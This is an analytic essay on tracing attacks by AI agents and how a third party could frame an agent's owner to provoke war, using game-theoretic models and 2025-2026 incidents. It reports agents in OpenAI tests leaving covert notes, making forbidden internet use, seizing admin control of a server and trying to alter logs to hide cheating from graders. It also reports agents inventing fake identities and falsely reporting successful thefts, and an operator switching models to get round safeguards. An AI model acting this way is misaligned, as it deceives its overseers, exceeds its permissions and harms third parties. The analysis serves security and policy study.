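OpenAI had missed several chances to discover what its agents were doing. In May agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and by 26 May an internal team had seen both the notes and forbidden internet use. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline and fixed some of its weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

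If Hugging Face had accused OpenAI on 17 July, OpenAI could have sincerely denied responsibility and been wrong, like the owner in the power-grid example. Even an innocent owner can't be sure it is innocent until it has searched its own systems, and that search may take longer than its rival will wait.

Agents may also interfere with the records an owner needs. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used. Many test runs also shared one Artifactory credential, so the credential alone could not show which agent had acted.

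Schneier asked his readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and thought this "would be an international crisis". The technical evidence could have been identical, and the company might have come forward just as quickly with the same explanation, but American officials would have had to decide whether to believe that the attack was an accident. OpenAI's records showed that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but a suspicious government could have dismissed similar records from a Chinese company as a cover story.

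### Other accidents

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. If nobody in Australia had noticed before then, the victim did not help identify the agent responsible. Such a long delay is less likely after a destructive attack, such as one that causes a blackout, because the victim would know that something had happened.

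In July, agents in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used fake identities against the maintainer of a real software project. Tuquero, apparently describing the same incident, writes that an agent invented identities to try to trick people into installing malicious code. Anyone who investigated these identities would have found that the people did not exist. The institute, which had set up the tests, was much better placed to explain what happened. But if the software had belonged to a hostile government, investigators would have traced the incident to an arm of the British state, and that government would have had some reason to call it an attack.

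Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations' systems. Accidents like these can make the operator's records look more important than they usually are, because the public often hears of an accident only when the operator finds and discloses it. If the operator doesn't disclose it and the victim can't trace the agent, the case never becomes public.

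### Russian comments on an exposed server

On 16 November 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported what it called the first fully automated attack of its kind. Its researchers had found a system named exploit_agent, which compared programs before and after security updates to work out which flaws the updates had fixed. It then wrote code to exploit them and used it without a human operator, mostly against French media, entertainment and education websites.

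Google found stolen data, attack scripts and the system's settings on a server the attackers had left open to the internet. The Romanian outlet Realitatea's *Google* (2026) reports that the settings files contained comments and technical notes in Russian, including one about access keys for automated exploitation. Google linked the operation to Russian speakers because of these comments and notes, but it named no group and offered no evidence that the Russian state was involved.

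Some press reports left out how thin the evidence was. UA.News' *Google reports first autonomous AI attack on French websites*, relaying an Israeli newspaper, says that Russian-speaking hackers developed the tool and does not mention the comments. A reader could easily conclude that Russia had attacked France.

The Russian outlet Pravda.ru objected that the comments prove very little, because a Russian speaker could live in any country and a programmer could have copied the code from a public source. It added that attackers often plant such clues and that AI models can now write convincing notes in dozens of languages. Pravda.ru would have had reason to say this even if Russia were guilty, but its objections are sound against blaming the Russian state. They are weaker against the claim that the attackers spoke Russian, since people usually write working notes in a language they read.

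The attackers may have left the server exposed through carelessness, which would make the notes more trustworthy, but an instigator who wanted investigators to find false clues would also leave it exposed. One script was for removing similar tools that other attackers had installed, which suggests ordinary criminals competing for the same machines. Nobody has shown that the comments were planted, and nobody has publicly identified who wrote them.

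In May 2026, Google reported that criminal groups had prepared to exploit an unknown flaw that would let them bypass two-factor authentication. According to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026), Google detected the use of AI from signs in the code such as overly explanatory comments and a made-up severity rating. These signs suggest that an AI model helped write the code, but they don't identify who gave it the task.

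### One tool with many users

ARTEX is an open-source program that directs a team of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a network. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for legitimate security testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, defence companies and others. ARTEX has no model of its own (Shivam, 2026, *ARTEX explained*). The user connects it to one or more models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The developer withdrew the original in October, but copies are still circulating.

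Recognising the AI offensive framework ARTEX in an attack does little to identify the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft had seen four Chinese and two North Korean groups use it, and that another company had counted more than 130 variants. Its users can also change the network details that simple detection methods look for. Microsoft must have had other evidence for naming the six groups.

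The security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose owners had accidentally exposed their entire databases, including their instructions to the agents. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes a campaign to steal cryptocurrency in which the agents produced 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 objectives, with no further prompting. Such a database can show that somebody ordered an attack but may not reveal who.

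The agents' own reports were not always true. In the cryptocurrency campaign, agents sometimes mistook a successful server reply for a successful theft, but the attacker earned nothing. Investigators who relied on the log alone would have overestimated the damage. An agent's false claim of success could matter as much as a mistake about who sent the agent when a government is deciding how hard to retaliate.

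Records held by AI companies would also have been incomplete or misleading. Three of the ten installations had American models set up. When the safeguards of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model hindered the operator, the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models. No single company would therefore have seen the whole campaign. If the victim had recognised only the later models, it might have suspected China without good reason.

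Stolen accounts create a similar problem. Amazon recorded agents in its decoy systems between 3 October and 5 November, and concluded with moderate confidence that they were using ARTEX. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026), the agents were looking for keys to commercial AI services, and the attackers used stolen keys to pay for further searches. The AI company's records would list the person whose key they had stolen as the customer. An instigator could exploit this by running an attack through an account stolen from the owner's armed forces.

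### Who held the decisive evidence?

| Case | First suspicion | Who traced it | Main evidence | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Not public | Anthropic | Suspicious use of Claude Code | Ten days of investigation |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 84 days until the government heard |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | An unknown model, with no named suspect | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | Matching credentials, a shared storage account and OpenAI's records | Seven days after the break-in ended |
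| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Not public | Google, but only to Russian speakers | Files on the attackers' server | No culprit named |
| ARTEX attacks, from August 2026 | Varied | Microsoft, for six groups | More than the tool itself | No single figure |

In the GTG-1002 case, the company running the model held the decisive evidence. The same was mostly true of the attack on Hugging Face, though the victim also had important clues. For exploit_agent and the ARTEX databases, the most revealing evidence was on the attackers' machines.

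At least one victim's own investigators also named a culprit. In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented LAMEHUG, malicious software that got new commands from a language model as it ran. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that the Ukrainian team attributed it to Russian state-sponsored hackers. LAMEHUG was simpler than the agents in the later cases, and Ukraine had long experience of Russian cyberattacks. A country that already knows an attacker well may need less help from the model company, but that familiarity also helps anyone impersonating the attacker.

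The records of a company that runs the model for its users are usually the best evidence of which account or test gave the instructions. If the attackers run everything themselves, that evidence is on their own computers.

A rival investigating an attack by a hijacked agent would depend on the owner's logs. If the instigator used a stolen copy instead, the owner would have no record of the attack, and the records that could clear the owner would be on the instigator's servers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn of a similar difficulty with open models on private machines, which no model provider or cloud company can monitor.

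Investigators sometimes get into such servers. But Check Point found only ten exposed databases, while 1,608 ARTEX installations were reachable from the internet, a ratio of about 0.6 percent. It may have missed some, and other investigators have legal or technical means of access that Check Point lacked. Even so, an intelligence service trying to start a war would presumably be more careful than the criminals whose databases Check Point found.

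### How long did identification take?

The times in the table are not all measured the same way. The ten days for GTG-1002 began when Anthropic noticed the campaign, which may have been well after it started. The 84 days for the Medicare portal include any time OpenAI took to tell the government, so they may be a poor measure of how hard the agent was to trace. For a catalytic war, the relevant period runs from when the rival sees the damage to when it knows who was responsible.

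The attack on Hugging Face gives the best estimate of how long identification takes. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in the week of 13 July, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so identification took about a week at most. Conditions were unusually good because both companies were willing to share evidence, OpenAI's monitoring tool happened to raise an alert, and neither company feared an attack by the other. Two hostile governments might never compare their lists of stolen credentials.

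The FBI said that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. An instigator's agent could do its damage in an afternoon, while the owner of a captured or impersonated agent might need days to find out whether that agent was involved.

Slow identification does not always make retaliation more likely, because the victim may have nobody to blame. For several days, Hugging Face could trace its attack only to an unknown model operating from a stranger's server. An instigator would try to give the victim a suspect by using a familiar agent or a genuine credential.

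## When does framing the owner pay, and when does the rival retaliate?

Framing the owner benefits the instigator if the rival is likely to retaliate before it discovers the trick and the instigator can bear the risk of exposure. The rival should retaliate only if it is sure enough of the owner's guilt, given what it would gain by punishing the right party and lose by punishing the wrong one. Three game-theoretic models describe these decisions more precisely, but none includes an instigator that wants two other countries to fight, so they need some adapting.

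### How sure the rival needs to be

Baliga and colleagues model one defender, here the rival, and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets a chance to attack, and it does so if the gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation. The defender then sees a "signal", meaning all its evidence about the attack, including the location of the servers and the style of any malicious code. The defender can miss a real attack, see one that never happened, or detect a real one and blame the wrong party.

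To judge a suspect, the defender combines how often that suspect would attack with how well it fits the evidence. If every suspect is equally likely to get the opportunity and there are no false alarms, the probability *b* that suspect 1 is guilty is

*b* = *p*₁*s*₁ / (*p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ).

Here *p* is the chance that a suspect attacks when it can, and *s* is the chance that its attack would produce this evidence.

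The defender gains *y* from retaliating but loses 1 unit if the suspect is innocent. If it believes the suspect is guilty with probability *b*, its expected loss is 1 − *b*, so it retaliates only if *y* > 1 − *b*. If *y* is 0.25, it has to be more than 75 percent sure of the suspect's guilt. Public anger after a deadly attack would raise *y*, so the defender would act on weaker evidence.

Baliga and his co-authors assume that *y* is always below 1, so the defender never gains by hitting a suspect it knows to be innocent. Their model therefore covers honest mistakes but not staged pretexts such as Gleiwitz.

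### How one aggressor emboldens the others

Suppose attacks by two countries would leave the same evidence, and each country attacks in 20 percent of its opportunities. After an attack, each is 50 percent likely to be guilty. If the first country starts attacking in 60 percent of its opportunities, the defender should be 75 percent sure that the first country is responsible for an attack and 25 percent sure that the second is. The second country now faces less risk of retaliation, so it has reason to attack more often too. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga explains that if the United States expects Russian attacks, China or even France could hack it and Russia would probably get the blame.

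This does not lead to endless escalation, because suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the other. If both double their attacks, each is as suspect as before. Baliga and his co-authors prove that the game has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies that no player would gain by abandoning alone. In that equilibrium, a very aggressive country holds back somewhat because the defender suspects it first, while a less aggressive country takes advantage of being overlooked.

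A defender therefore can't deal with its enemies one at a time. If it threatens only the two it fears most, it encourages the others to attack, and those extra attacks make the two main suspects look less guilty.

An instigator benefits from the owner's bad reputation in the same way. In the power-grid example, the rival had already caught the owner's agent in its networks, so it was ready to believe that the owner had attacked again.

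### When better attribution backfires

Better evidence usually helps a defender, but not always. Baliga and colleagues show that reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, as does detecting more attacks when the new evidence clearly identifies the culprit. But deterrence can weaken if the defender detects more attacks without being able to tell who carried them out.

In their invented example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, while another third look Israeli and the rest look Saudi. Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 percent. Evidence against Israel is then correct 76 percent of the time, and evidence against Saudi Arabia is always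 correct, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

Now suppose Iran starts to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. If attack rates stayed the same, evidence against Saudi Arabia would be right only 38 percent of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking whenever it can. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence in Israeli guilt falls to about 62 percent and it stops retaliating against Israel as well. Iran then deters no attacks, even though it detects more of them than before.

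Looking for extra certainty can also backfire. In another example, the United States learns that some North Korean attacks contain a distinctive piece of code. If investigators find the code, they can be certain that North Korea attacked. If they don't, they take weaker evidence against North Korea less seriously, because a real North Korean attack might have contained the code. With the numbers used in the example, the chance of retaliation after weak evidence falls from two-thirds to one-third, and the chance of an attack rises from 25 to 33 percent.

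The same could happen to a rival that developed a fingerprint test for the owner's agent. But if the rival is reluctant to retaliate on weak evidence, an innocent owner is also safer, so a change that weakens deterrence may still make a catalytic war less likely. The greater danger is that the rival considers the test conclusive when a stolen copy of the agent would pass it.

### Which owner would an instigator imitate?

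Baliga and his co-authors extend their model to false flags by letting one attacker imitate any of the others. They find that, other things being equal, this attacker is more likely to imitate a party that is aggressive, easy to detect, easy to identify or easy to copy.

An aggressive party is useful to imitate because the defender already suspects it. Being easy to identify also makes a party more vulnerable to framing. When a country's attacks nearly always leave its own distinctive evidence, the defender learns to trust that evidence. Evidence against a country whose attacks often look like somebody else's is less convincing, so there is less reason to forge it.

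However, if an attacker always imitated the same country, the defender would eventually learn to suspect the attacker whenever that country's signature appeared. In equilibrium, the attacker may therefore divide its imitations among several countries.

An attacker would be most tempted to imitate an AI agent with a long record of attacks and a signature that investigators knew well. Making an agent more recognisable may therefore make its owner a better target for framing, though a secure credential or watermark also makes the agent harder to copy. The owner is worst off if its agent is easy to both recognise and fake.

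The imitator in this model only wants to avoid blame, so it does equally well whether the defender punishes somebody else or is too confused to punish anyone. An instigator of catalytic war fails if the rival does nothing, so it needs a more convincing forgery and has to frame an owner that would fight back. Baliga recognised the instigator's motive when he told Kellogg Insight that people who want a war between the United States and China "have every reason to do a hack that looks like China did it".

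### What a captured copy changes

Suppose the owner and the instigator are equally likely to have attacked the rival's power grid. If the owner did it, investigators have a 90 percent chance of finding its agent's signature. If the instigator did it with a crude imitation, they have only a 2 percent chance of finding something they accept as that signature. When they do find it, the probability that the owner is guilty is

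0.9 / (0.9 + 0.02) ≈ 0.98.

If the instigator has captured a real copy, its attack might leave the signature 80 percent of the time. The probability then becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The signature has therefore become almost useless as evidence of who attacked. A rival that bombed the owner whenever it found the signature would hit the wrong country about 47 percent of the time.

The rival will calculate this correctly only if it knows that the instigator might have a copy. Otherwise it will still be 98 percent sure that the owner attacked, even though the signature now appears in most of the instigator's attacks. The table shows how the rival's belief should change as it assigns a higher probability to capture.

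| Rival's estimate of the chance that the instigator has a copy | Belief in the owner's guilt after finding the signature |
| --- | --- |
| 0 percent | 98 percent |
| 10 percent | 90 percent |
| 26 percent | 80 percent |
| 50 percent | 69 percent |
| 100 percent | 53 percent |

A rival that requires 80 percent certainty should therefore not retaliate if it thinks the chance that the instigator has a copy is more than about one in four. Both an instigator and an embarrassed owner have good reason to keep a theft secret, although secrecy makes the owner easier to frame.

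The 90 percent figure may also be too high, because a guilty owner that wanted to stay anonymous would try to remove its agent's signature. Suppose investigators therefore found the signature in only 30 percent of the owner's attacks. If they knew that the instigator had a copy, finding the signature should *reduce* their belief in the owner's guilt from 50 percent to 27 percent, since an instigator would want them to find it. Leaders might consider this argument too clever after a deadly attack, especially if the owner made it.

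### An excuse for guilty owners

Once everybody knows that agents can be stolen, a guilty owner can claim that its agent was stolen. Baliga and colleagues note that states already avoid responsibility for cyberattacks by falsely claiming that someone imitated them. They suggest that worries about false flags help explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to China.

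In the example, suppose the rival must be 80 percent certain of the owner's guilt before it retaliates. If the rival hasn't considered the possibility of capture, an owner that attacks has a 90 percent chance of leaving its signature and suffering retaliation. If the rival then learns that the instigator has a copy, its belief that the owner is guilty falls to 53 percent, and the owner can attack without being punished. The same doubt protects an innocent owner, so the rival can't remove the excuse without putting an innocent owner at greater risk.

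The excuse of a stolen copy becomes weaker if the owner uses it too often. If the owner became four times as likely to attack as the instigator, a rival that found the signature would be 82 percent confident that the owner was responsible, and it would start retaliating again. The instigator could then start a catalytic war by framing the owner, even though the rival knew about the stolen copy.

### The blame game

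Edwards and colleagues instead model the decision as a "blame game", in which player A chooses whether to attack player B, and B chooses whether to blame A. Blame can mean a public accusation or a counterattack. A is "vulnerable" if blame would hurt it, perhaps because B can strike back or because A's political position is weak. B may or may not know whether A is vulnerable.

If B does not know, its decision depends on four quantities:

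- *v* is the probability, in B's judgement, that A is vulnerable.
- *g* is what B gains by blaming a vulnerable A.
- *C* is what B loses by blaming an A that it can't hurt, including damage to its reputation and any retaliation by A.
- *n* is what B loses by doing nothing, for example because the public is angry.

Blaming A brings B an expected *vg* − (1 − *v*)*C*, while doing nothing brings −*n*. B has already suffered the damage from the attack either way. It should therefore blame A if

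*v* > (*C* − *n*)/(*g* + *C*).

The formula in the paper's conclusion is different, but this one follows from the payoffs. If *C* is 60, *g* is 40 and *n* is 20, B should blame A when it thinks A is more than 40 percent likely to be vulnerable. If public anger raises *n* to 50, the threshold falls to 10 percent. An instigator can therefore make blame more likely by choosing an attack that the public would be angry at its leaders for ignoring.

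The threshold concerns A's vulnerability and does not directly measure its guilt, so B (the rival) could be right that it can hurt A (the owner) but wrong that A attacked. Edwards and his co-authors model a third party's involvement by assuming that B sincerely believes A is responsible. B then blames A if the usual conditions hold. If A would respond to that blame by attacking B, the third party has broken the peace between them.

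Peace in this model requires both sides to be vulnerable, since a party that can't be hurt always attacks. How easily an instigator can exploit that peace depends on the expectations behind it. If A refrains because it knows B would blame it, an instigator can use B's readiness to act by framing A. But B probably won't respond to a false-flag attack if it is too unsure to blame anyone and A refrains only because it overestimates what B knows.

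Unequal ability to trace attacks creates another danger. A country that is poor at tracing them, and doubts that it could hurt its opponent by blaming it, is likely to be attacked. Edwards and his co-authors suggest that such a country might attack first because it has little to lose, and that peace would be more stable if both sides improved their attribution. An instigator could more easily provoke a country that already felt this exposed.

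### Provocation without a disguise

A third party may be able to cause a conflict even if everybody knows who it is. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, study two leaders who each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. A hawkish action might mean sending troops to disputed territory or starting a war. It has a private cost *c*, which differs between leaders. A leader who is hawkish while the other is dovish gains *m*, and one who is dovish while the other is hawkish loses *d*. If a leader thinks the other will be hawkish with probability *p*, the net gain from being hawkish is

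*m* − *c* + (*d* − *m*)*p*.

With *m* = 2, *d* = 6 and *c* = 4, this equals 4*p* − 2. The leader prefers peace but will act aggressively if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Two such leaders can therefore turn against each other out of fear alone.

Baliga and Sjöström then add a "provocateur" who wants one country, A, to be hawkish and knows how its leader is inclined. The provocateur can only send a public message, such as an inflammatory visit to a holy site. It does so when A's leader would choose peace unless frightened. Country B's leader sees the provocation and becomes much more likely to act aggressively. A's leader expects this and does the same.

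The provocateur can cause harm even by staying silent. If there is no provocation, B's leader can infer that A's leader is not a waverer and is therefore more likely to be a committed hawk. Both leaders would be better off without the provocateur, or if they both ignored it, but they may not trust each other, and ignoring a provocation can make a leader look weak.

Provocation works only if *d* is greater than *m*, so that each side responds to aggression with aggression. If the other side's aggression makes a leader back down instead, a provocateur has no influence. It can also fail if the provocateur misjudges A's leader, who may stay peaceful while B turns hawkish.

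An attack with a captured agent could have a similar effect without completely fooling the rival. If the rival is only 53 percent sure that the owner attacked, it may not bomb anything but may put its forces on alert. The owner could take this as preparation for a strike and put its own forces on alert. Each government might then act mainly out of fear of the other, as in Kahn's example of the accidental submarine attack.

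The comparison is inexact because Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur wants A to be aggressive and would prefer B to give way, whereas an instigator who wants the two sides to weaken each other needs both to fight.

### The instigator's own sum

An ordinary attacker hopes that nobody will retaliate. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) assumes that the attacker gains *B* if it escapes retaliation and loses *C* if it doesn't. It attacks if the chance of retaliation is less than *B*/(*B* + *C*). If *B* is 20 and *C* is 80, a 20 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it.

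The instigator wants retaliation, as long as it falls on the owner. Ignoring what the operation costs to prepare, the attack pays if

*rW* > *eX*,

where *r* is the chance that the rival retaliates against the owner, *W* is the instigator's gain if that happens, *e* is the chance of exposure and *X* is the loss from being exposed.

Suppose *W* is 100, *X* is 200 and there is a 10 percent chance of exposure, so the expected loss is 20. As before, the rival retaliates if it is at least 80 percent sure. The sum then depends on what the instigator has and what the rival knows:

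| Instigator's method | Chance of retaliation against the owner | Expected gain | Worth trying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crude imitation | 2 percent | 2 | No |
| Captured copy, theft unknown to the rival | 80 percent | 80 | Yes |
| Captured copy, theft known to the rival | 0 percent | 0 | No |

Investigators would accept a crude imitation only 2 percent of the time, although the rival would be convinced if they did. They accept a captured copy much more often, but their finding no longer convinces the rival once it knows about the theft. The instigator therefore has to act while the theft is still secret.

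A desperate instigator has less to lose from exposure. If an instigator has a 40 percent chance of gaining 100 from retaliation and a 30 percent chance of losing 200 from exposure, its expected loss of 60 exceeds its expected gain of 40. If it is already losing a war and would lose only 50 from exposure, the expected loss falls to 15 and the attack is worthwhile. This matches Kahn's view that desperate countries were more dangerous than ambitious ones.

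The effect of exposure also depends on its timing. If the instigator is exposed only after the war has badly weakened the owner and the rival, they may be unable to punish it. But if they stop fighting and turn on the instigator together, it could suffer far more than if it had been exposed before the attack.

The instigator may also have to persuade more than one government. Aambø models an alliance whose members vote on retaliation, and counts an attack blamed on the wrong party as a false alarm. Suppose each of four members has a 30 percent chance of being wrongly convinced. The chance of mistaken retaliation is 30 percent if one country decides alone, about 8 percent if at least three must agree, and below 1 percent if all four must agree. If the owner is guilty and each member has a 90 percent chance of recognising this, the alliance retaliates about 95 percent of the time when three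 votes are enough, compared with 66 percent when all four are needed.

In Aambø's simulations of a four-member alliance, leaving the decision to one country performed worst, and a majority was usually the best threshold. But the calculation assumes members make independent mistakes, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely. A captured agent could leave the same misleading evidence for all of them. Voting would then offer much less protection unless some members had their own sources of intelligence.

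### Sabotage of AI projects

One proposal for keeping the peace between AI powers could make it easier to frame them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower could start a nuclear war and survive it. Under MAIM, a country would hold back from seeking dominance through much more capable AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

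*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of possible sabotage, from cyberattacks and "model poisoning" (corrupting a model) up to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The threat alone might deter countries from provocative projects. According to the paper, this situation may arise by default, even if nobody formally adopts the policy.

But a country that has openly threatened sabotage becomes the obvious suspect when a rival's data centre fails. If the threats made the owner seem four times as likely as the instigator to attack, the rival would again be 82 percent sure of the owner's guilt after finding the signature, even if it knew about the stolen copy. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, such an owner is attractive to imitate.

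A third country might also sabotage an AI project because it fears falling behind both leading powers and wants to delay them. If it used one power's agent to damage the other's data centre, it would slow the victim's project and might provoke the victim to retaliate against the agent's owner. The third country would therefore gain something even if no war followed, though no known case fits this pattern.

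The debate about MAIM has raised other difficulties that make misidentification more likely. *Refining MAIM*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that *Superintelligence Strategy* does not precisely define which projects would justify sabotage. Hendrycks has since given the example of thousands of AIs carrying out fully automated AI research. If a country has such a project and it suddenly fails, its government may assume that its rival was enforcing this limit. *Refining MAIM* leaves aside cases in which a third party does the deterring, so it does not settle how a country would tell a third party's sabotage from its main rival's.

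AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether governments can see enough of one another's AI progress for MAIM to work. Identifying a saboteur is a separate problem, and may be harder because the saboteur is trying to hide. A failed training run could also be an accident, and a government that mistook it for sabotage might blame a country that had done nothing.

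Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* rejects the idea that threats of sabotage would produce stability. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to MAIM's critics that the race to build superintelligence gives states reasons for conflict whether or not they adopt MAIM. This is a fair answer to part of the false-flag objection, since a country could be suspected of sabotage without having threatened it, but an explicit threat still increases the suspicion.

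MAIM might also make retaliation less likely in some cases. If both sides regarded limited sabotage as an expected response to a dangerous project, the victim might accept the loss. Damage to a computer system would probably cause less public anger than a blackout that killed hospital patients. An instigator that wanted a war would then have to choose a more severe attack, such as destroying a data centre, which would prompt a more serious investigation.

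### What the models leave out

Some of the models' advice changes if they include an instigator that welcomes retaliation. Baliga and colleagues find that giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, while giving it a milder one can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use the milder weapon instead. These results depend on every attacker fearing punishment. But an instigator hopes the rival will use its most destructive weapon on the owner. A milder option could let the rival's leaders respond to public anger without starting a war.

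The models also leave out the rival's ability to wait, which Schelling considered one of the best protections against this kind of mischief. If Baliga's model included waiting, the rival would benefit from it when the expected gain from better evidence exceeded the loss from delay.

The owner's response gets little attention either. In Baliga et al.'s model, a wrongly accused party can't strike back, and Edwards et al. include its retaliation only as part of the cost of blame. Baliga et al. speculate that misidentification could sometimes limit a conflict, because a country that can't tell who attacked it may not respond. This might apply if the rival retaliated with a secret cyberattack, but not if it bombed the owner's base, because the owner would know who had done it.

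Baliga's model also assumes that the defender knows every possible attacker. If a real rival hasn't considered the instigator and suspects no one but the owner, even weak evidence will seem to prove the owner's guilt.

Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of the related question of whether to strike a party one has located, and found that ten assumed a known set of players. In one of Dam's examples, the other party is certain to keep attacking, so striking it seems clearly better than doing nothing. That conclusion holds under every belief only if the chance that an unseen party will intervene is no more than about 45 percent over a short period, or about 4 percent over a much longer one. These are worst-case limits, because the unseen party might help or harm whoever strikes. The case for striking can therefore depend heavily on assuming that nobody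 else is involved, though the limits don't show that striking is usually wrong.

Governments would struggle to put reliable numbers into any of these models. Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers would find it hard to estimate the costs and beliefs in their blame game. The worked example is especially sensitive to the chance that somebody has captured the owner's agent, and the rival may have almost no evidence about that. Two advisers who agreed about all the evidence found in the power grid could still disagree about whether to retaliate, because one thought a capture was nearly impossible and the other thought it was fairly likely.

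## How could an innocent owner avoid retaliation?

An innocent owner has to make the rival doubt the evidence before the rival retaliates. The owner can try to prove that it did not order the attack, or warn the rival before the attack that somebody has stolen the agent. A guilty owner can imitate most of these moves, so they help little unless the rival is willing to wait and check. Proof of innocence also won't help if the rival punishes owners for anything their agents do, even after a theft.

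### Signed actions

An owner can have its agent sign each command with a digital signature, computed from the command's exact text and a private key that the owner keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the command has changed.

The owner can keep the private key apart from the model's weights in a hardware security module, a device that signs the data it receives but never releases the key. If a thief copies the weights, the stolen agent can't sign as the owner. But someone who hijacks a running copy doesn't need the key, because the device will keep signing the agent's commands. The owner can reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve the most destructive commands before the device signs them.

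Pointing out that the agent in the rival's power grid left no signatures would do little to clear the owner, because a guilty owner would also leave its attack unsigned. Suppose the rival thinks the owner and the instigator are equally likely to be responsible, and that a guilty owner would omit the signature 95 percent of the time. An instigator without the key could not sign at all. The probability that the owner is guilty is then 0.95/(0.95 + 1), or 49 percent, down from 50 percent.

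If an owner's signing key is stolen, the owner is worse off than if it had never signed anything, because its rival has learned to trust its signature. The makers of Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, signed parts of it with keys belonging to Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese electronics companies. The signatures were valid and helped the program get past Windows security checks. Nobody concluded that Realtek had attacked Iran, since it had no plausible motive, but an owner in a border dispute would have one.

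An owner who loses a key can revoke it by announcing that nobody should trust signatures made with it after a certain time. This works only if the owner knows about the loss and the rival hears the announcement. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, created more than 500 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed in July and revoked the ones it found, but it did not tell the public and it missed one for Google. Somebody used that certificate to spy on Google users in Iran until late August.

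A thief may also backdate a signature to before the owner revoked the key, unless an independent service records when each signature is made. A guilty owner could revoke its own key an hour before attacking, then claim somebody had stolen it.

### Attestation and agent identifiers

Hardware attestation lets a computer prove what software it is running. A chip computes a short digest of the software and signs it with a key built in by the manufacturer. An owner could use attestation to show that its machines were running a particular version of the agent, along with logging software that recorded everything the agent did. If the owner also sent a digest of each day's log to a neutral body, it could not rewrite the log after an attack without being detected.

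These records cover only the machines that the owner chooses to include. A guilty owner could run the attack from a secret computer, which would be easy to hide because running a copy of an agent takes far less computing power than training one. The owner is also well placed to falsify the records, because it has physical access to the machines. In October 2025 an academic team published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The team extracted attestation keys from Intel's system and could then forge the system's reports.

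*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, was an early proposal in which each running copy of an AI system could have its own identifier, linked to information such as its past incidents. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses tying an agent to the legal identity of a person or company. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents within organisations.

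Agent identifier schemes suit commerce, where an agent usually has to identify itself before anyone will deal with it. A bank can turn away an agent that has no identifier, but an agent can break into a power grid without one. Identifiers could still make crude framing harder by stopping an impostor from using ordinary services in the owner's name, but the owner can't use them to show that an unidentified agent belonged to somebody else.

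### Announcing a theft

An owner that discovers a theft could tell the rival before anyone uses the stolen agent. In the earlier worked example, the rival's confidence that the owner was guilty fell from 98 percent to 53 percent when the rival knew the instigator had a copy. A warning would therefore protect the owner and remove most of the instigator's reason to attack.

An owner that warned a rival about the theft would have to admit that it could not protect one of its most sensitive weapons, and perhaps that the weapon existed. The warning would be most useful if it described the stolen version in enough detail for the rival to recognise it, but the same details would help the rival defend itself against the owner's current agent. Many owners would prefer to keep quiet and hope that the thief only wanted to study the model.

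The rival also has to decide whether to believe the warning. Baliga and colleagues suggest adding communication to their attribution model, but expect each suspect to send only messages that reduce its own risk of retaliation. A warning is informative only to the extent that honest owners give it more often than dishonest ones.

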